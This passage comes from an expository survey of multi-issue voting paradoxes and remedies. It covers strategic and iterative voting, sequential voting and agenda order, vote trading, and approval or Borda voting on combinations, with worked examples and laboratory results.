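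The proof requires every situation to have at least a small chance of arising, so that no voter can ignore any of them. This condition holds if the range of preferences includes separable voters of every kind, or if, for each combination of votes, there are some naive voters who always cast that ballot. An equilibrium among the strategic voters therefore exists when the group also includes such naive voters.

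If voters can place any values on the combinations of outcomes, it is never an equilibrium for everyone to vote sincerely. A sincere ballot depends only on the voter's favorite combination, while the best ballot also depends on how much the voter would lose if another issue went the wrong way. Voters who share a favorite may differ greatly in how much they would lose, so some of them should vote differently from others.

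If all voters see the issues as complements, there is a more orderly equilibrium. Two issues are complements if the value of passing both plus the value of passing neither is at least the sum of the values of passing each one alone. In this equilibrium, a voter with a stronger preference for passing more issues votes yes on at least as many as a voter with a weaker one, so an observer can learn something about voters' preferences from their ballots. Suppose the issues are elected offices, and everyone prefers a government united under one party. A voter who picks more Republicans is then further to the right. If some voters instead prefer divided government, the same ballot could come from one of them or from a centrist.

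### Elections that stay unpredictable

When a known 75% of voters favor a single proposal, the result of a large election is practically certain. With two linked issues, this can fail. In one of Ahn and Oliveros's examples, the voters fall into four groups of nearly equal size:

- YY > YN > NN > NY
- YN > NN > NY > YY
- NN > NY > YY > YN
- NY > YY > YN > NN

About three-quarters of voters prefer YY to YN, YN to NN, NN to NY, and NY to YY. So whatever combination voters expect, a large majority prefers one that differs on a single issue. If voters were sure the outcome would be YY, for example, about three-quarters would vote against the first issue, and YY wouldn't happen.

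So no confident prediction can be self-fulfilling. Ahn and Oliveros prove that in every equilibrium of a large election, both results remain uncertain, however many people vote and even though everyone knows the distribution of preferences. Each issue's expected vote share must be so close to 50% that chance variation in the preferences of those who turn up can decide the result. The example also works with unequal groups, as long as each is between about 23.4% and 25% of the electorate.

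Linked preferences alone don't produce this kind of uncertainty. The example also has no Condorcet winner, and the majority's view of each issue depends on how the other is decided. Ahn and Oliveros conjecture that large elections are predictable when the majority preference is separable and has no cycles, but they have proved this only with additional assumptions.

### When the Condorcet winner wins

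With two issues, Ahn and Oliveros show that a local Condorcet winner is the near-certain result of an equilibrium exactly when one issue is almost certain to be decided as in that winner if the other is tied. If YY is the Condorcet winner, either the second issue must be almost certain to pass when the first is tied, or the first must be almost certain to pass when the second is tied. Neither holds in the example where 90% of voters want both. The condition is more likely to hold when large majorities prefer the combination to each of its neighbors, and when the minorities who prefer each neighbor are similar in size. Adding the 5% who want only the second issue helps because it brings those minorities closer in size.

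If the Condorcet winner meets a stronger condition, that both issues go its way in such ties, voters don't need to be very sophisticated. A voter who expects the Condorcet winner to win and votes on each issue accordingly casts the same ballot as one who works out what a tie would imply.

The Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only possible near-certain result when all voters see the issues as complements, or all see them as substitutes, and the majority's preferred answer on each issue doesn't depend on the outcome of the other. To see why, suppose the issues are complements and YY is the Condorcet winner. The majority prefers YN to NN, because it wants the first issue to pass whether or not the second does. Each voter in that majority likes the first issue even more if the second passes, so voting yes on it is best for them in every case. The first issue therefore passes, and so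 does the second, by the same argument. The pool-and-court vote doesn't meet these conditions, because all five voters want the pool if the court fails, but four of them don't if the court passes.

Strategic voters are better than sincere ones at avoiding the worst outcome, a Condorcet loser. In a large election on two issues, a Condorcet loser can't be the near-certain outcome, except where the majority preference includes exact ties. Ahn and Oliveros leave open whether it can sometimes win, and whether any of their positive results about the Condorcet winner extend to three or more issues.

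### Voters who want the same thing

These difficulties arise because voters disagree about which combination of outcomes is best. Deciding the issues together seems to do less harm when voters share a goal and differ only in what they know, as jurors ideally do. In *The Condorcet Jur(ies) Theorem*, Ahn and Oliveros (2014) ask whether one large committee should decide two issues, such as the verdicts on two defendants, or whether a separate committee should decide each.

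They prove that if one of the two formats has equilibria that reach the best result with a probability approaching one as the number of voters grows, so does the other. A large group with common interests therefore can't justify choosing one format over the other by its ability to pool information. The theorem doesn't guarantee that large committees will find such an equilibrium, and it doesn't apply to small groups such as a jury of twelve.

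### Voting more than once

When all issues are decided at once, voters can't see how the other issues will turn out before they vote. To address this, Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem in referendum elections*, propose repeating the vote so that voters can revise their ballots after seeing each result. In their computer simulations of paradox-prone elections with two and three issues, repeated voting made voters significantly better off on average.

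In the pool-and-court vote, this works if voters revise one at a time. After both proposals pass 3–2, one voter who wants only one of the facilities switches to no on both. The town then gets the other facility, and no voter can get a result they prefer by changing their own vote. If voter 1 or 2 moves first, the town gets the court, and if voter 3 or 4 does, it gets the pool, which is the Condorcet winner.

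But the revisions may never stop. Kavner, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*, give this example with three voters and two issues:

- Voter 1: NY > YY > YN > NN
- Voter 2: NN > NY > YY > YN
- Voter 3: YN > YY > NN > NY

| Step | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere ballots | NY | NN | YN | NN |
| Voter 1 switches | YY | NN | YN | YN |
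| Voter 2 switches | YY | NY | YN | YY |
| Voter 1 switches back | NY | NY | YN | NY |
| Voter 2 switches back | NY | NN | YN | NN |

Voter 3 has separable preferences and never changes their vote. Voters 2 and 3 disagree about the first issue, so voter 1 decides it, and voters 1 and 3 disagree about the second, so voter 2 decides it. Voter 1 wants the two answers to differ and voter 2 wants them to match, so one of them is always dissatisfied. At each step only one change improves anyone's result, so letting the voters move in a different order wouldn't lead to a stable outcome.

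Kavner and colleagues then allow voters to be unsure of the current count. Voters change an answer only if doing so would help in at least one of the situations they consider possible and hurt in none. On yes-or-no issues, voters who are unsure of the count on an issue have more reason to change their answer to it, because they see more chances to be pivotal, but uncertainty about the other issues gives them less reason, because they are less sure which answer they want.

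Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that voting settles, but two added conditions do. One is that the issues have a common order in which every voter's preference on each issue depends only on earlier ones. If voting cycled, all issues before the earliest one on which anyone changes their answer would stay fixed. Preferences on that issue would then stay fixed too, so a voter who switched their answer would have no reason to switch back. In the three-voter example, no common order exists because voter 1's preference on the first issue depends on the second, and voter 2's preference on the second depends on the first.

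The other condition is that voters always know more about the count on the issue they are changing than about the rest, perhaps because they check it just before voting. The proof uses the voter who is least sure about the other issues. This voter switches an answer back only if they were sure that some other issue would go one way and later sure that it would go the other way. For that to happen, somebody must have changed their vote on that other issue while thinking it was close. But then the least certain voter would also have thought it was close, which is a contradiction. Neither condition is enough when issues have more than two possible answers.

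Kavner and colleagues simulated repeated voting with 7 to 19 voters and two to five issues, using 10,000 random electorates for each setting. Cycles were common when voters knew the exact count, but only five occurred when voters had any uncertainty. Repeated voting left voters better off on average than sincere voting did, but the gain shrank as uncertainty grew.

The pool-and-court vote shows why. Suppose each voter thinks the reported counts could be off by one vote. Voter 1 sees both proposals ahead 3–2 and would stop voting for the pool if sure that the court would pass. But the court might fail, and then switching could leave the town with neither. The other three voters who dread getting both are in the same position. So nobody changes their vote, voting ends immediately, and the town builds both, which is the Condorcet loser.

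Results on a single vote among three or more alternatives are similarly mixed. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) studies repeated plurality voting, where voters can revise their ballots and the alternative with the most votes wins. In the worst case, these revisions leave the group worse off by an amount proportional to the number of voters, but when preferences are random, they make the group better off on average.

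### How people vote in the laboratory

Grandi, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, tested these ideas on 147 people. Each took part in nine elections on two issues, presented as choosing the row and the column of a payoff table. They saw their own payoffs but nobody else's. In the first four elections, they voted once, in groups of seven. In the other five, they voted repeatedly in groups of three, five or seven, and saw the counts and the result after every round. These repeated elections ended when the same result had come up for three rounds, or after twelve rounds.

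In the first election, everyone had separable preferences, so sincere voting was always best. But about a quarter of subjects voted against their own interests on at least one issue, including 7.5% who did so on both. Although Grandi and colleagues consider such mistakes uncommon, the mistakes had a large effect. Sincere ballots would have elected the Condorcet winner by 4–3 on each issue, but only 24% of groups elected it.

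The main question was what people do when their preference on one issue depends on the outcome of the other. For voter 1 in the pool-and-court vote, a yes on the pool can lead to the best result or the worst, while a no can lead only to the two in between. Grandi and colleagues call the yes vote optimistic and the no vote pessimistic. Depending on the election, 63% to 82% of subjects made the optimistic choice. This supports the common assumption, which Lang and Xia had considered arbitrary, that people vote on each issue according to their favorite combination.

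The subjects may not have felt optimistic. Some probably just found their best outcome in the table and voted for its row and column. But three of the one-shot elections gave subjects the same ranking of outcomes with different payoffs, and subjects were less likely to gamble when the payoffs were 0, 2, 3 and 4 than when they were 0, 1, 2 and 3 or 0, 1, 2 and 4. Some subjects must therefore have weighed the stakes, since the change in payoffs would not have affected anyone who simply voted for their favorite outcome.

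If everyone had voted sincerely in those three elections, the groups would have elected the Condorcet loser. They actually elected the Condorcet winner 19%, 24% and 5% of the time. The 5% was for the payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 4, which made the best outcome most attractive.

When they could vote again, subjects responded to being pivotal, but too inconsistently for the theory's sequences of best responses to describe their behavior well. Those who could have improved the result by changing their vote did so 46% of the time. Those who were pivotal but could only have made the result worse for themselves changed their vote 36% of the time, and those who weren't pivotal and hadn't gotten their best result changed 35% of the time. Among subjects with separable preferences, who never had a good reason to change, 47% did so at least once, compared with 59% of those with nonseparable preferences.

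Repetition still helped voters, whose average payoff rose between the first and last rounds in four of the five repeated elections and stayed the same in the fifth. However, groups didn't consistently get better at electing the Condorcet winner. In the four elections that had one, the share of groups electing it rose from 35% to 49% in one, stayed at 24% in another, and fell in the other two, from 52% to 29% and from 29% to 18%.

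The election with the largest fall closely resembles the choice between the pool and the court. With the rows and columns relabeled as answers, its payoffs were:

| Result | Voters 1–3 | Voters 4–6 | Voter 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YN | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.14 |
| NY | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.29 |
| YY | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.29 |
| NN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NY is the Condorcet winner, but YN has almost as high an average payoff. The average payoff can therefore rise even as fewer groups choose NY, if more groups move from YY or NN to YN. This fits Grandi and colleagues' conclusion that the gains came mostly from avoiding bad outcomes, not from improving on good ones.

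They also warn that they chose elections in which voting again could improve the result. On an ordinary ballot, where the first result is often acceptable, repeating the vote would probably help less. Their subjects also couldn't talk to one another. Six of the seven voters in the last example did well under either YN or NY, and could have agreed on one of them in a short conversation before the first vote.

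## Does voting on the issues one after another help?

A group can decide the issues one at a time and announce each result before the next vote, instead of letting voters revise their ballots. Many groups already use this method, called sequential voting. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, mention a committee that fills a full professorship before an assistant professorship, and the co-owners of a building, who usually decide whether to install a lift before deciding minor matters.

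When the issues come up in turn, a sincere vote naturally means picking the answer that appears in the voter's favorite among the combinations still possible. Suppose the five voters in the pool-and-court vote all do this, starting with the pool. Voters 1, 2 and 5 support it, and it passes 3–2. Voters 1 to 4 now know the pool is coming, so they vote against the court, which fails 1–4. The town gets the pool alone, the Condorcet winner, instead of both facilities, which four of the five voters ranked last.

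If they vote on the court first, however, it passes 3–2 and the pool then fails 1–4. The town gets the court alone, although three of the five prefer the pool alone. Sequential voting avoids the bad outcome in both cases, but the order determines which facility the town builds.

### Never the worst combination, but sometimes nearly the worst

Lacy and Niou found that sequential voting never selects a Condorcet loser or a combination that every voter ranks last. When the last issue comes up, only two combinations are left, and each voter knows what both contain. The majority picks the one it prefers, so the winning combination always beats at least one rival head to head.

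It may beat only one. Lang and Xia give an example with three issues, shown here with 101 voters:

- 50 voters: YYN > NNN > … > YNY > YYY
- 50 voters: YNY > NNN > … > YYY > YYN
- 1 voter: NYY > NNN > NYN > NNY > YYY > YYN > YNN > YNY

The first issue passes 100–1, because the first two groups' favorites include it. The second passes 51–50, with the first group and the single voter in favor. The third also passes 51–50, because the second group joins the single voter once YNY is no longer possible. The result is YYY, which 50 voters rank last and another 50 rank second from last. It beats YYN by one vote and loses to the other six combinations. All 101 voters rank YYY below each of the four combinations in which the first issue fails, including NNN, which is everyone's second choice and the Condorcet winner.

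The problem began with the first vote, when 100 voters said yes hoping for a combination that did not win. By the last vote, everyone knew which combinations they were choosing between, but the better ones had already been ruled out. Lang and Xia point out that the guarantee against Condorcet losers matters less as the number of issues grows. With ten issues, the last vote decides between only two of the 1,024 combinations.

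### When a sincere vote is well defined

Lang and Xia look for cases where voters never have to guess like this. They require an order of the issues, the same for every voter, in which each voter's preference on an issue depends only on the issues before it. If the group votes in that order, every voter has a definite preference on each issue when it comes up. The same condition stopped repeated voting from cycling in the previous section.

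Planning a dinner meets the condition if people's choice of wine depends on the main dish, but their choice of main dish doesn't depend on the wine. The group should then settle the main dish first. Lang and Xia also suggest that voters' preferences for vice-president may depend on who becomes president, but not the reverse.

Calaway's invented city can also meet this condition, if voters' views on each team don't depend on the other decisions and they want a stadium only if there is a team. When the city voted on everything at once, it got a stadium and no team. If it votes on the teams first, both teams still fail, but the stadium then fails too because its supporters no longer have a reason to want it. Building nothing may disappoint the 74% who wanted at least one team, but it is better than an empty stadium.

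The pool-and-court vote fails the condition because voters 1 to 4 want each facility only if the other isn't built. Whichever facility comes first, they have to guess whether the other will be built. Lang and Xia handle such cases by treating the two questions as a single issue with four possible answers, which can still be one step in a longer sequence of votes.

One voting order can suit everyone even if voters see different links between the issues, as long as the links together don't form a loop. If one voter's view of the wine depends on the main dish, and another's view of the dessert depends on the wine, voting on the main dish, then the wine, then the dessert suits both. But if a third voter's view of the main dish depends on the dessert, no order suits everyone.

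The condition is weaker than separability but still demanding. With two issues, 12 of the 24 possible rankings meet it for a given voting order, compared with 8 that are separable. With three issues, 1,400 of the 40,320 rankings do, or about 3.5%, compared with 384. These counts are a poor guide to real voters, whose links between issues may run mostly one way. In the 2004 survey described earlier, far more respondents let their view of an assault weapons ban depend on background checks than the reverse. Voting on background checks first would therefore leave few people guessing about a result that affects their other vote. No order would help much with taxes and education spending, where links in both directions were common.

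When the condition holds and everyone votes sincerely, sequential majority voting elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Suppose the group has followed the Condorcet winner's answers up to the next issue. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the combination that differs from it on that issue alone. Their preference on that issue doesn't depend on anything still undecided, so they vote for the Condorcet winner's answer. The same happens on every later issue.

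### Voters who look ahead

Voters may also consider how each result will affect later votes. Xia and colleagues illustrate the possible effects with three residents who vote on a pool and then on a tennis court. Each combination lists the pool first.

| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YY | YN | NY |
| 2 | NY | YY | NN |
| 3 | YN | NY | YN |
| 4 | NN | NN | YY |

These preferences meet Lang and Xia's condition. Voters 1 and 2 want the pool whether or not there is a court, and voter 3 never wants it. If everyone votes sincerely, the pool passes 2–1. Voters 2 and 3 don't want a court if there is a pool, so the court then fails 1–2, and the town gets only the pool.

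Now suppose the voters know one another's preferences. They can work out the result by starting with the last vote:

1. If the pool has passed, voters 2 and 3 will vote against the court. The result will be the pool alone.
2. If the pool has failed, all three voters will vote for the court. The result will be the court alone.
3. The first vote is therefore really a choice between the pool alone and the court alone. Voters 1 and 3 prefer the court alone, so they vote against the pool, which fails 1–2.

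The town gets only the court. Voter 1 has separable preferences and wants the pool in every case, yet does better by voting against it. This can't happen when a group decides all issues at once, but in a sequential vote the result on the pool changes how voters 2 and 3 vote on the court. Lang and Xia had already used the same preferences to prove that sequential majority voting is not strategy-proof, even when their condition holds.

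Reversing the order changes both results:

| | Pool first | Court first |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere voters | Pool alone | Both |
| Strategic voters | Court alone | Pool alone |

If the court comes first, strategic voters know that the pool will pass 2–1 whatever happens to the court. The first vote is then a choice between both facilities and the pool alone, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the pool alone. Sincere voters also choose the pool alone when the pool comes first. Xia and colleagues prove that if preferences meet Lang and Xia's condition for some order, strategic voters who take the issues in the reverse order reach the same result as sincere voters who follow the original order. A committee that wants that result would therefore need to know whether its voters are sincere or strategic before choosing the order.

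None of the three results in the table is clearly right, because a majority prefers both facilities to the court alone, the court alone to the pool alone, and the pool alone to both.

### Strategic voting as a knockout tournament

The same backward reasoning works for any number of issues. At the last vote, nobody can gain by voting for the combination they like less. Voters can therefore predict the last result, so the second-to-last vote is also a choice between two known combinations, and so on back to the first vote. Apart from ties, each set of strict rankings leads to a single outcome, whereas strategic voting on all the issues at once often has several equilibria. The reasoning assumes that everyone knows everyone else's full ranking, which is plausible for a small committee but not for a city.

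Xia and colleagues point out that this process is equivalent to a knockout tournament. In the first round, each combination is paired with the one that differs from it only on the last issue. In the next round, each winner is paired with the winner that gives the same answers on all but the last two issues, and so on until the final, which decides the first issue. The group never holds most of these contests, because voters work out the results in advance. With ten issues, the winning combination has won ten head-to-head contests.

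A Condorcet winner beats every other outcome in a head-to-head majority vote, so strategic voters always elect it if there is one, whatever the order of the issues. In the five-voter pool-and-court vote, they build the pool alone even if the court comes first, because voter 5 sees that voting for the court would leave the town without the pool. The 101 voters in Lang and Xia's example would choose NNN instead of YYY. Looking ahead solves the problem in both cases, even though neither meets Lang and Xia's condition.

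### How bad the winner can be

Without a Condorcet winner, the winning combination can be one that every voter ranks near the bottom. Xia and colleagues show that, in the worst case with p issues and at least 2p² + 1 voters, every voter ranks it among their last p/2 + 2 choices, rounded down.

With ten issues and at least 201 voters, preferences can be such that every voter ranks the winner among the bottom seven of the 1,024 combinations. All the voters also prefer the same 969 combinations to the winner.

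At least one voter must rank the winning combination seventh from last or higher. The winner has beaten ten rivals, each with the support of at least 101 of the 201 voters. That makes at least 1,010 cases of a voter preferring the winner to a rival, or slightly more than five per voter, so at least one voter must prefer it to six or more of them. But the winner never faces the other combinations, of which there are over a thousand.

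Xia and colleagues also construct preferences for which the same bad combination wins whatever order the issues are voted on. One version has ten issues and 2,025 voters, and the winner is yes on everything. Its ten neighbors each have a single no, and the other 1,013 combinations have at least two.

- For each of the other combinations, there is one voter who ranks it last. These 1,013 voters put the remaining others at the top, then the winner, then the neighbors.
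- The other 1,012 voters put the neighbors at the top, then the others, and the winner last.

The winner beats each of its ten neighbors by 1,013 to 1,012, and each neighbor beats each of the 1,013 remaining combinations by the same margin. Whatever the order of the issues, every opponent the winner meets comes from a part of the tournament that contains exactly one neighbor, which has already eliminated everything else there. The winner therefore faces only its neighbors. Any of the remaining combinations would have beaten it by 2,024 to 1, and no voter ranks it higher than 12th from the bottom.

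These are worst cases, and the results don't show how often similar ones occur. The example depends on a cycle of majorities, each won by a single vote, and no such example is possible when there is a Condorcet winner. The measure also depends only on the most satisfied voter, so a dictatorship would get a perfect score. But the theorem does show that the paradoxes of issue-by-issue voting can arise even when voters know everything about one another's preferences, and can leave them with a combination that is worse for all of them than almost any other.

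### Which preferences repair the damage

If all voters have separable preferences, looking ahead makes no difference, because no result can change how anyone votes later. Sincere and strategic voters then reach the same combination in every order, and they would also reach it by voting on all the issues at once. With an odd number of voters and ten issues, at least one voter is on the winning side of at least six issues. That voter prefers the result to the 63 combinations that differ from it only on some or all of those six issues, so they rank it at least 64th from the bottom. Xia and colleagues show that in some cases no voter ranks it higher.

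Lexicographic preferences help much more. A voter has them if they care about each issue more than all the later ones combined, although their preference on an issue may depend on earlier results. An example is the ranking YY > YN > NN > NY for the sports team and stadium in the first section.

Voters with such preferences have no reason to vote insincerely, because no later result could make up for losing the current issue. A majority gets its way on the first issue, and all of its members rank the result in their top half. A majority also gets its way on the second issue, and the two majorities must share at least one voter, who ranks the result in the top quarter. Lang and Xia also prove that the result is then always a Condorcet winner, as in the earlier case of voters who agree on which issues matter most.

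The table compares the worst cases for ten issues and an odd number of voters, at least 221. Each figure is the winner's place, counted from the bottom, in the most satisfied voter's ranking of the 1,024 combinations.

| Every voter's preferences | Sincere voters | Strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, in the voting order | 769th | 769th |
| Separable | 64th | 64th |
| Each issue depends only on earlier ones | 64th | 7th to 10th |

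By this measure, Lang and Xia's condition protects sincere voters as well as separable preferences do, but it gives strategic voters almost no protection. Even when the condition holds, strategic voters may choose a combination that is Pareto-dominated by at least 624 others.

The results also support the common habit of taking the most important decisions first, at least when voters agree on which those are.

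### Who sets the order

When voters are strategic, the order of the issues can greatly affect the result. With three issues, some preferences lead to a different result under each of the six possible orders. With four or more, Xia and colleagues prove that for some preferences, every combination wins under some order. With ten issues, 182 voters are enough for this to happen, so a chair who knew those voters' preferences and could choose the order could bring about any of the 1,024 combinations. But if there is a Condorcet winner and voters are strategic, the chair can't change the result by changing the order.

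When voters are sincere, a chair who chooses the order of the votes may be able to change the result even if there is a Condorcet winner. In *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?*, Conitzer, Lang and Xia consider thirty residents, ten with each of the three rankings from the pool-and-court vote. The town builds only the facility it votes on first, so a chair who likes tennis will start with the court. If some order meets Lang and Xia's condition, a chair who insisted on another would probably look suspicious. No order meets it here, so neither choice looks odd.

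Conitzer and colleagues offer some reassurance about a chair who might choose the order of voting to control the result. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order makes a chosen combination win, and also whether some order makes it lose. Unless P = NP, no method can quickly answer either question in every case, even if the chair knows how each voter would vote on every issue after any set of earlier results.

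In practice, the difficulty of the calculation is a weak safeguard. Ten issues have about 3.6 million orders, and a computer can try them all. Knowing how people will vote is a bigger obstacle for the chair. With ten issues, a full description of one voter's behavior has 196,830 entries, although Conitzer and colleagues note that most votes probably depend on only a few other issues. Voters may also be hard to predict. Someone who would support the pool whether the court had passed or failed should also support it while the court is undecided, but psychological experiments show that people sometimes violate this kind of consistency.

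The order can affect which issues come to a vote. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, study groups whose members can add issues to the agenda or leave them unsettled. A member who expects to lose on an issue would rather not raise it, as when members of a learned society don't nominate a candidate who would be voted down. Barberà and Gerber find that almost any number of issues may reach a vote, depending on members' preferences. A chair who can't remove an issue may be able to order the votes so that nobody wants to raise it.

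Sequential voting also takes time, since each result must be known before the next vote begins. A committee can do this in an afternoon, but a city would need a separate polling day for each issue. Lacy and Niou conclude that legislatures are better suited to sequential voting than referendums are. Legislators are also more likely to know one another's preferences, which makes them more likely to vote strategically.

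## Can vote trading or voting on packages do better?

Sequential voting gives people more information before each vote, but their ballots still contain only one answer per issue. Other remedies let voters trade votes, choose among whole combinations, or put extra weight on the issues they care about most. These remedies require more information than issue-by-issue majority voting, and most create new opportunities for strategic voting.

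### Trading votes

In vote trading, or logrolling, two voters each give up a vote on an issue they care less about in return for a vote on one they care more about. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put this practice at the center of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Tullock argued that trading would lead a group to the Condorcet winner if there is one and would end majority cycles if there isn't, as Casella and Macé (2020) recount in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*

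The first claim looks doubtful, because only the majority combination can be a Condorcet winner when preferences are separable, and the group gets that combination without trading.

William Riker and Steven Brams published an influential counterexample to the optimistic view in 1973. In their example, three voters decide six issues. The table shows how much each voter values each issue passing, and a failed issue is worth zero.

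| Issue | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −4 |

Without trading, every issue passes 2–1 and each voter gets a total of 2. But voter 2 badly wants to stop issue 2, and voter 3 badly wants to stop issue 1. If voter 2 trades their vote on issue 1 for voter 3's vote on issue 2, both issues fail. The other pairs can make similar deals.

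| Trades so far | Issues that fail | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 | 1, 2 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 | 1 to 4 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 | All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade raises both traders' payoffs by 2 and lowers the third voter's by 6. Trading stops when no pair can gain from another trade, and by then all three voters are worse off than when they started. Refusing to trade wouldn't have protected voter 1, whose payoff was −4 after the other two traded.

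### Where trading ends

Riker and Brams allowed trades only between pairs. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, let any group of voters exchange votes on any number of issues, as long as the trade would give every member a better outcome if the vote took place immediately. They call an allocation of votes stable if no group can make such a trade. They prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation, for any separable preferences and any number of issues.

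The proof scores each voter by multiplying each vote they hold by how much they care about the issue, then adding the results. In Riker and Brams's example, voter 2 starts with a score of 18. The first trade replaces a vote on an issue worth 2 with a vote on an issue worth 4, so the score rises to 20. Scores can't rise forever because the number of votes is limited. So if voters trade only in pairs, and every traded vote affects a result, trading must end whatever order the trades come in.

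In larger groups, vote trading can cycle. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, seven voters decide four issues. Voters 1 to 4 each value a different issue at 2 and the other three at −1, while voters 5 to 7 want everything to pass. All four issues pass 4–3, which gives each of the first four voters −1. Those four can trade votes so that everything fails, which gives each of them 0. Voters 1 and 2 then do better by trading their votes back, so that their two favorite issues pass and they get 1 each. This leaves voters 3 and 4 with −2 each, so they trade back too, and all four issues pass again. Casella and Palfrey show that such cycles can't last forever if every possible improving trade has some chance of happening next.

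The same paper proves that a stable allocation always gives a Pareto-optimal result when there are no limits on who may trade. If every voter preferred some other combination, the whole group could trade its way there, so the allocation wouldn't be stable. This is consistent with Riker and Brams's example, where the allocation isn't stable in this sense because all the voters could gain by undoing their three trades together. But the guarantee requires the entire group to be able to make a deal, which is easy for three people but practically impossible for a city. The guarantee is also weak, because a combination can be Pareto-optimal even if it pleases only one voter.

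Trading can also take a group away from a Condorcet winner, as in this example from Casella and Palfrey with five voters:

| Issue | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Each issue passes 3–2, and YYY is the Condorcet winner. The voters then make three trades:

1. Voters 2 and 3 trade, and issues 1 and 2 fail.
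2. Voters 4 and 5 trade, and both issues pass again.
3. Voters 1 and 3 trade, and issues 2 and 3 fail.

The result is YNN, and it is stable. Voters 2, 4 and 5 all prefer YYY, but voter 3 prefers YNN and now holds three of the five votes on issue 2.

When there are only three voters or only two issues, trading always leads to the Condorcet winner if one exists. With two issues, every improving trade reverses both results, so the group can reach only the majority combination and its opposite, and it ends at whichever the majority prefers. This partly supports Tullock's second claim. In the earlier three-voter cycle, where YY was the majority combination, voters B and C would trade and the group would settle on NN. A majority would still prefer YN to NN, and trading ends the cycle only because the voters who now hold the votes won't give them up.

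Voters who foresee later trades don't do better. Casella and Palfrey find that such voters may be unable to reach a stable allocation of votes, and that the group gets the Condorcet winner only if nobody trades.

### Traders in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, had 85 students trade votes on computers in committees of five. Everyone could see what each member would earn from every issue and how many votes each held. A student could offer a vote on one issue for a vote on another, and had to confirm the trade after seeing how it would change the results. The market stayed open for two or three minutes, or longer if people were still trading.

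The final allocation was stable 76% of the time with two issues and 64% of the time in each of two versions with three issues. The share was the same whether or not the predicted outcome was the Condorcet winner. In all 29 cases, the theory correctly predicted whether voters would end up with more or less than one vote on an issue, though the students traded less than predicted. They held 1.43 votes on average where the theory predicted 2.07, and 0.56 where it predicted none.

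The theory seems to predict where trading ends better than it predicts the individual trades, many of which didn't immediately improve the result for both traders. The students were collecting votes on the issues they cared about most, perhaps as a precaution against other people's trades.

These students had far more information than most voters. A trade helps both sides only if it changes results, so each trader must give up a pivotal vote. To find a good trade, a voter must know which issues are close and what the potential partner wants. Committee members may know this, but two voters among 1.8 million have almost no chance of being pivotal on any issue.

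Trading also does not prevent insincere voting, since a voter who trades away a vote lets it count against their own preference. If the agreement is only a promise, the trader may break it. Casella and Palfrey avoid this problem by treating votes as physical ballots that change hands. Their model also assumes separable preferences, because the value of a vote on one issue would otherwise depend on the others.

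Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, study a market where voters buy and sell votes for money on a single yes-or-no issue. If any trade takes place in their equilibrium, one voter ends up with enough votes to decide alone, and the market can leave voters worse off on average than majority voting would.

### Negotiating before the vote

Voters can also keep their ballots and pay one another to fill them in differently. *Negotiable Votes* (Grandi, Grossi and Turrini, 2019) starts with an example of three voters and three issues. Each voter wants a different issue to pass, and they vote YNN, NYN and NNY. Every issue fails 1–2, so nobody gets what they wanted. No voter can do better alone, because each already votes yes on the only issue they care about.

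Suppose voter 1 promises voter 2 a small payment for voting yes on issue 1. Voter 2 doesn't care about issue 1, so any payment is enough. If voter 2 makes the same offer to voter 3 about issue 2, and voter 3 makes it to voter 1 about issue 3, each issue passes 2–1. The payments cancel out, and all three voters reach their goals.

Grandi, Grossi and Turrini prove more generally that, under certain conditions, such negotiations can remove sincere but inefficient equilibria and support efficient ones. Their voters have a fixed goal on some issues and will make deals on the rest. The scheme also requires voters to know one another's goals and keep their promises. It would probably work best in a committee whose members care about different things and expect to meet again. If two of the three voters opposed a project on principle, a small payment wouldn't change the result.

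### Voting on whole combinations

A vote on combinations can end in a tie, even though it seems suited to issues that depend on one another. In the pool-and-court vote, if each person votes for one combination and the one with the most votes wins, the pool alone and the court alone tie for first with two votes each.

Brams and colleagues propose two methods that take account of more than each voter's favorite combination. Under approval voting, people vote for as many combinations as they like. Under the Borda count, they rank the combinations. With four combinations, the first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last zero. The table assumes that each of the five voters approves of their top two combinations.

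| Combination | First choices | Approvals | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Court only | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both methods choose the pool alone, the Condorcet winner, and rank the combination that issue-by-issue majority would elect far below it. Brams and colleagues also point to all-or-nothing voters, who like YYY and NNN best and consider half-measures pointless. Such voters could approve both packages, which no issue-by-issue ballot allows.

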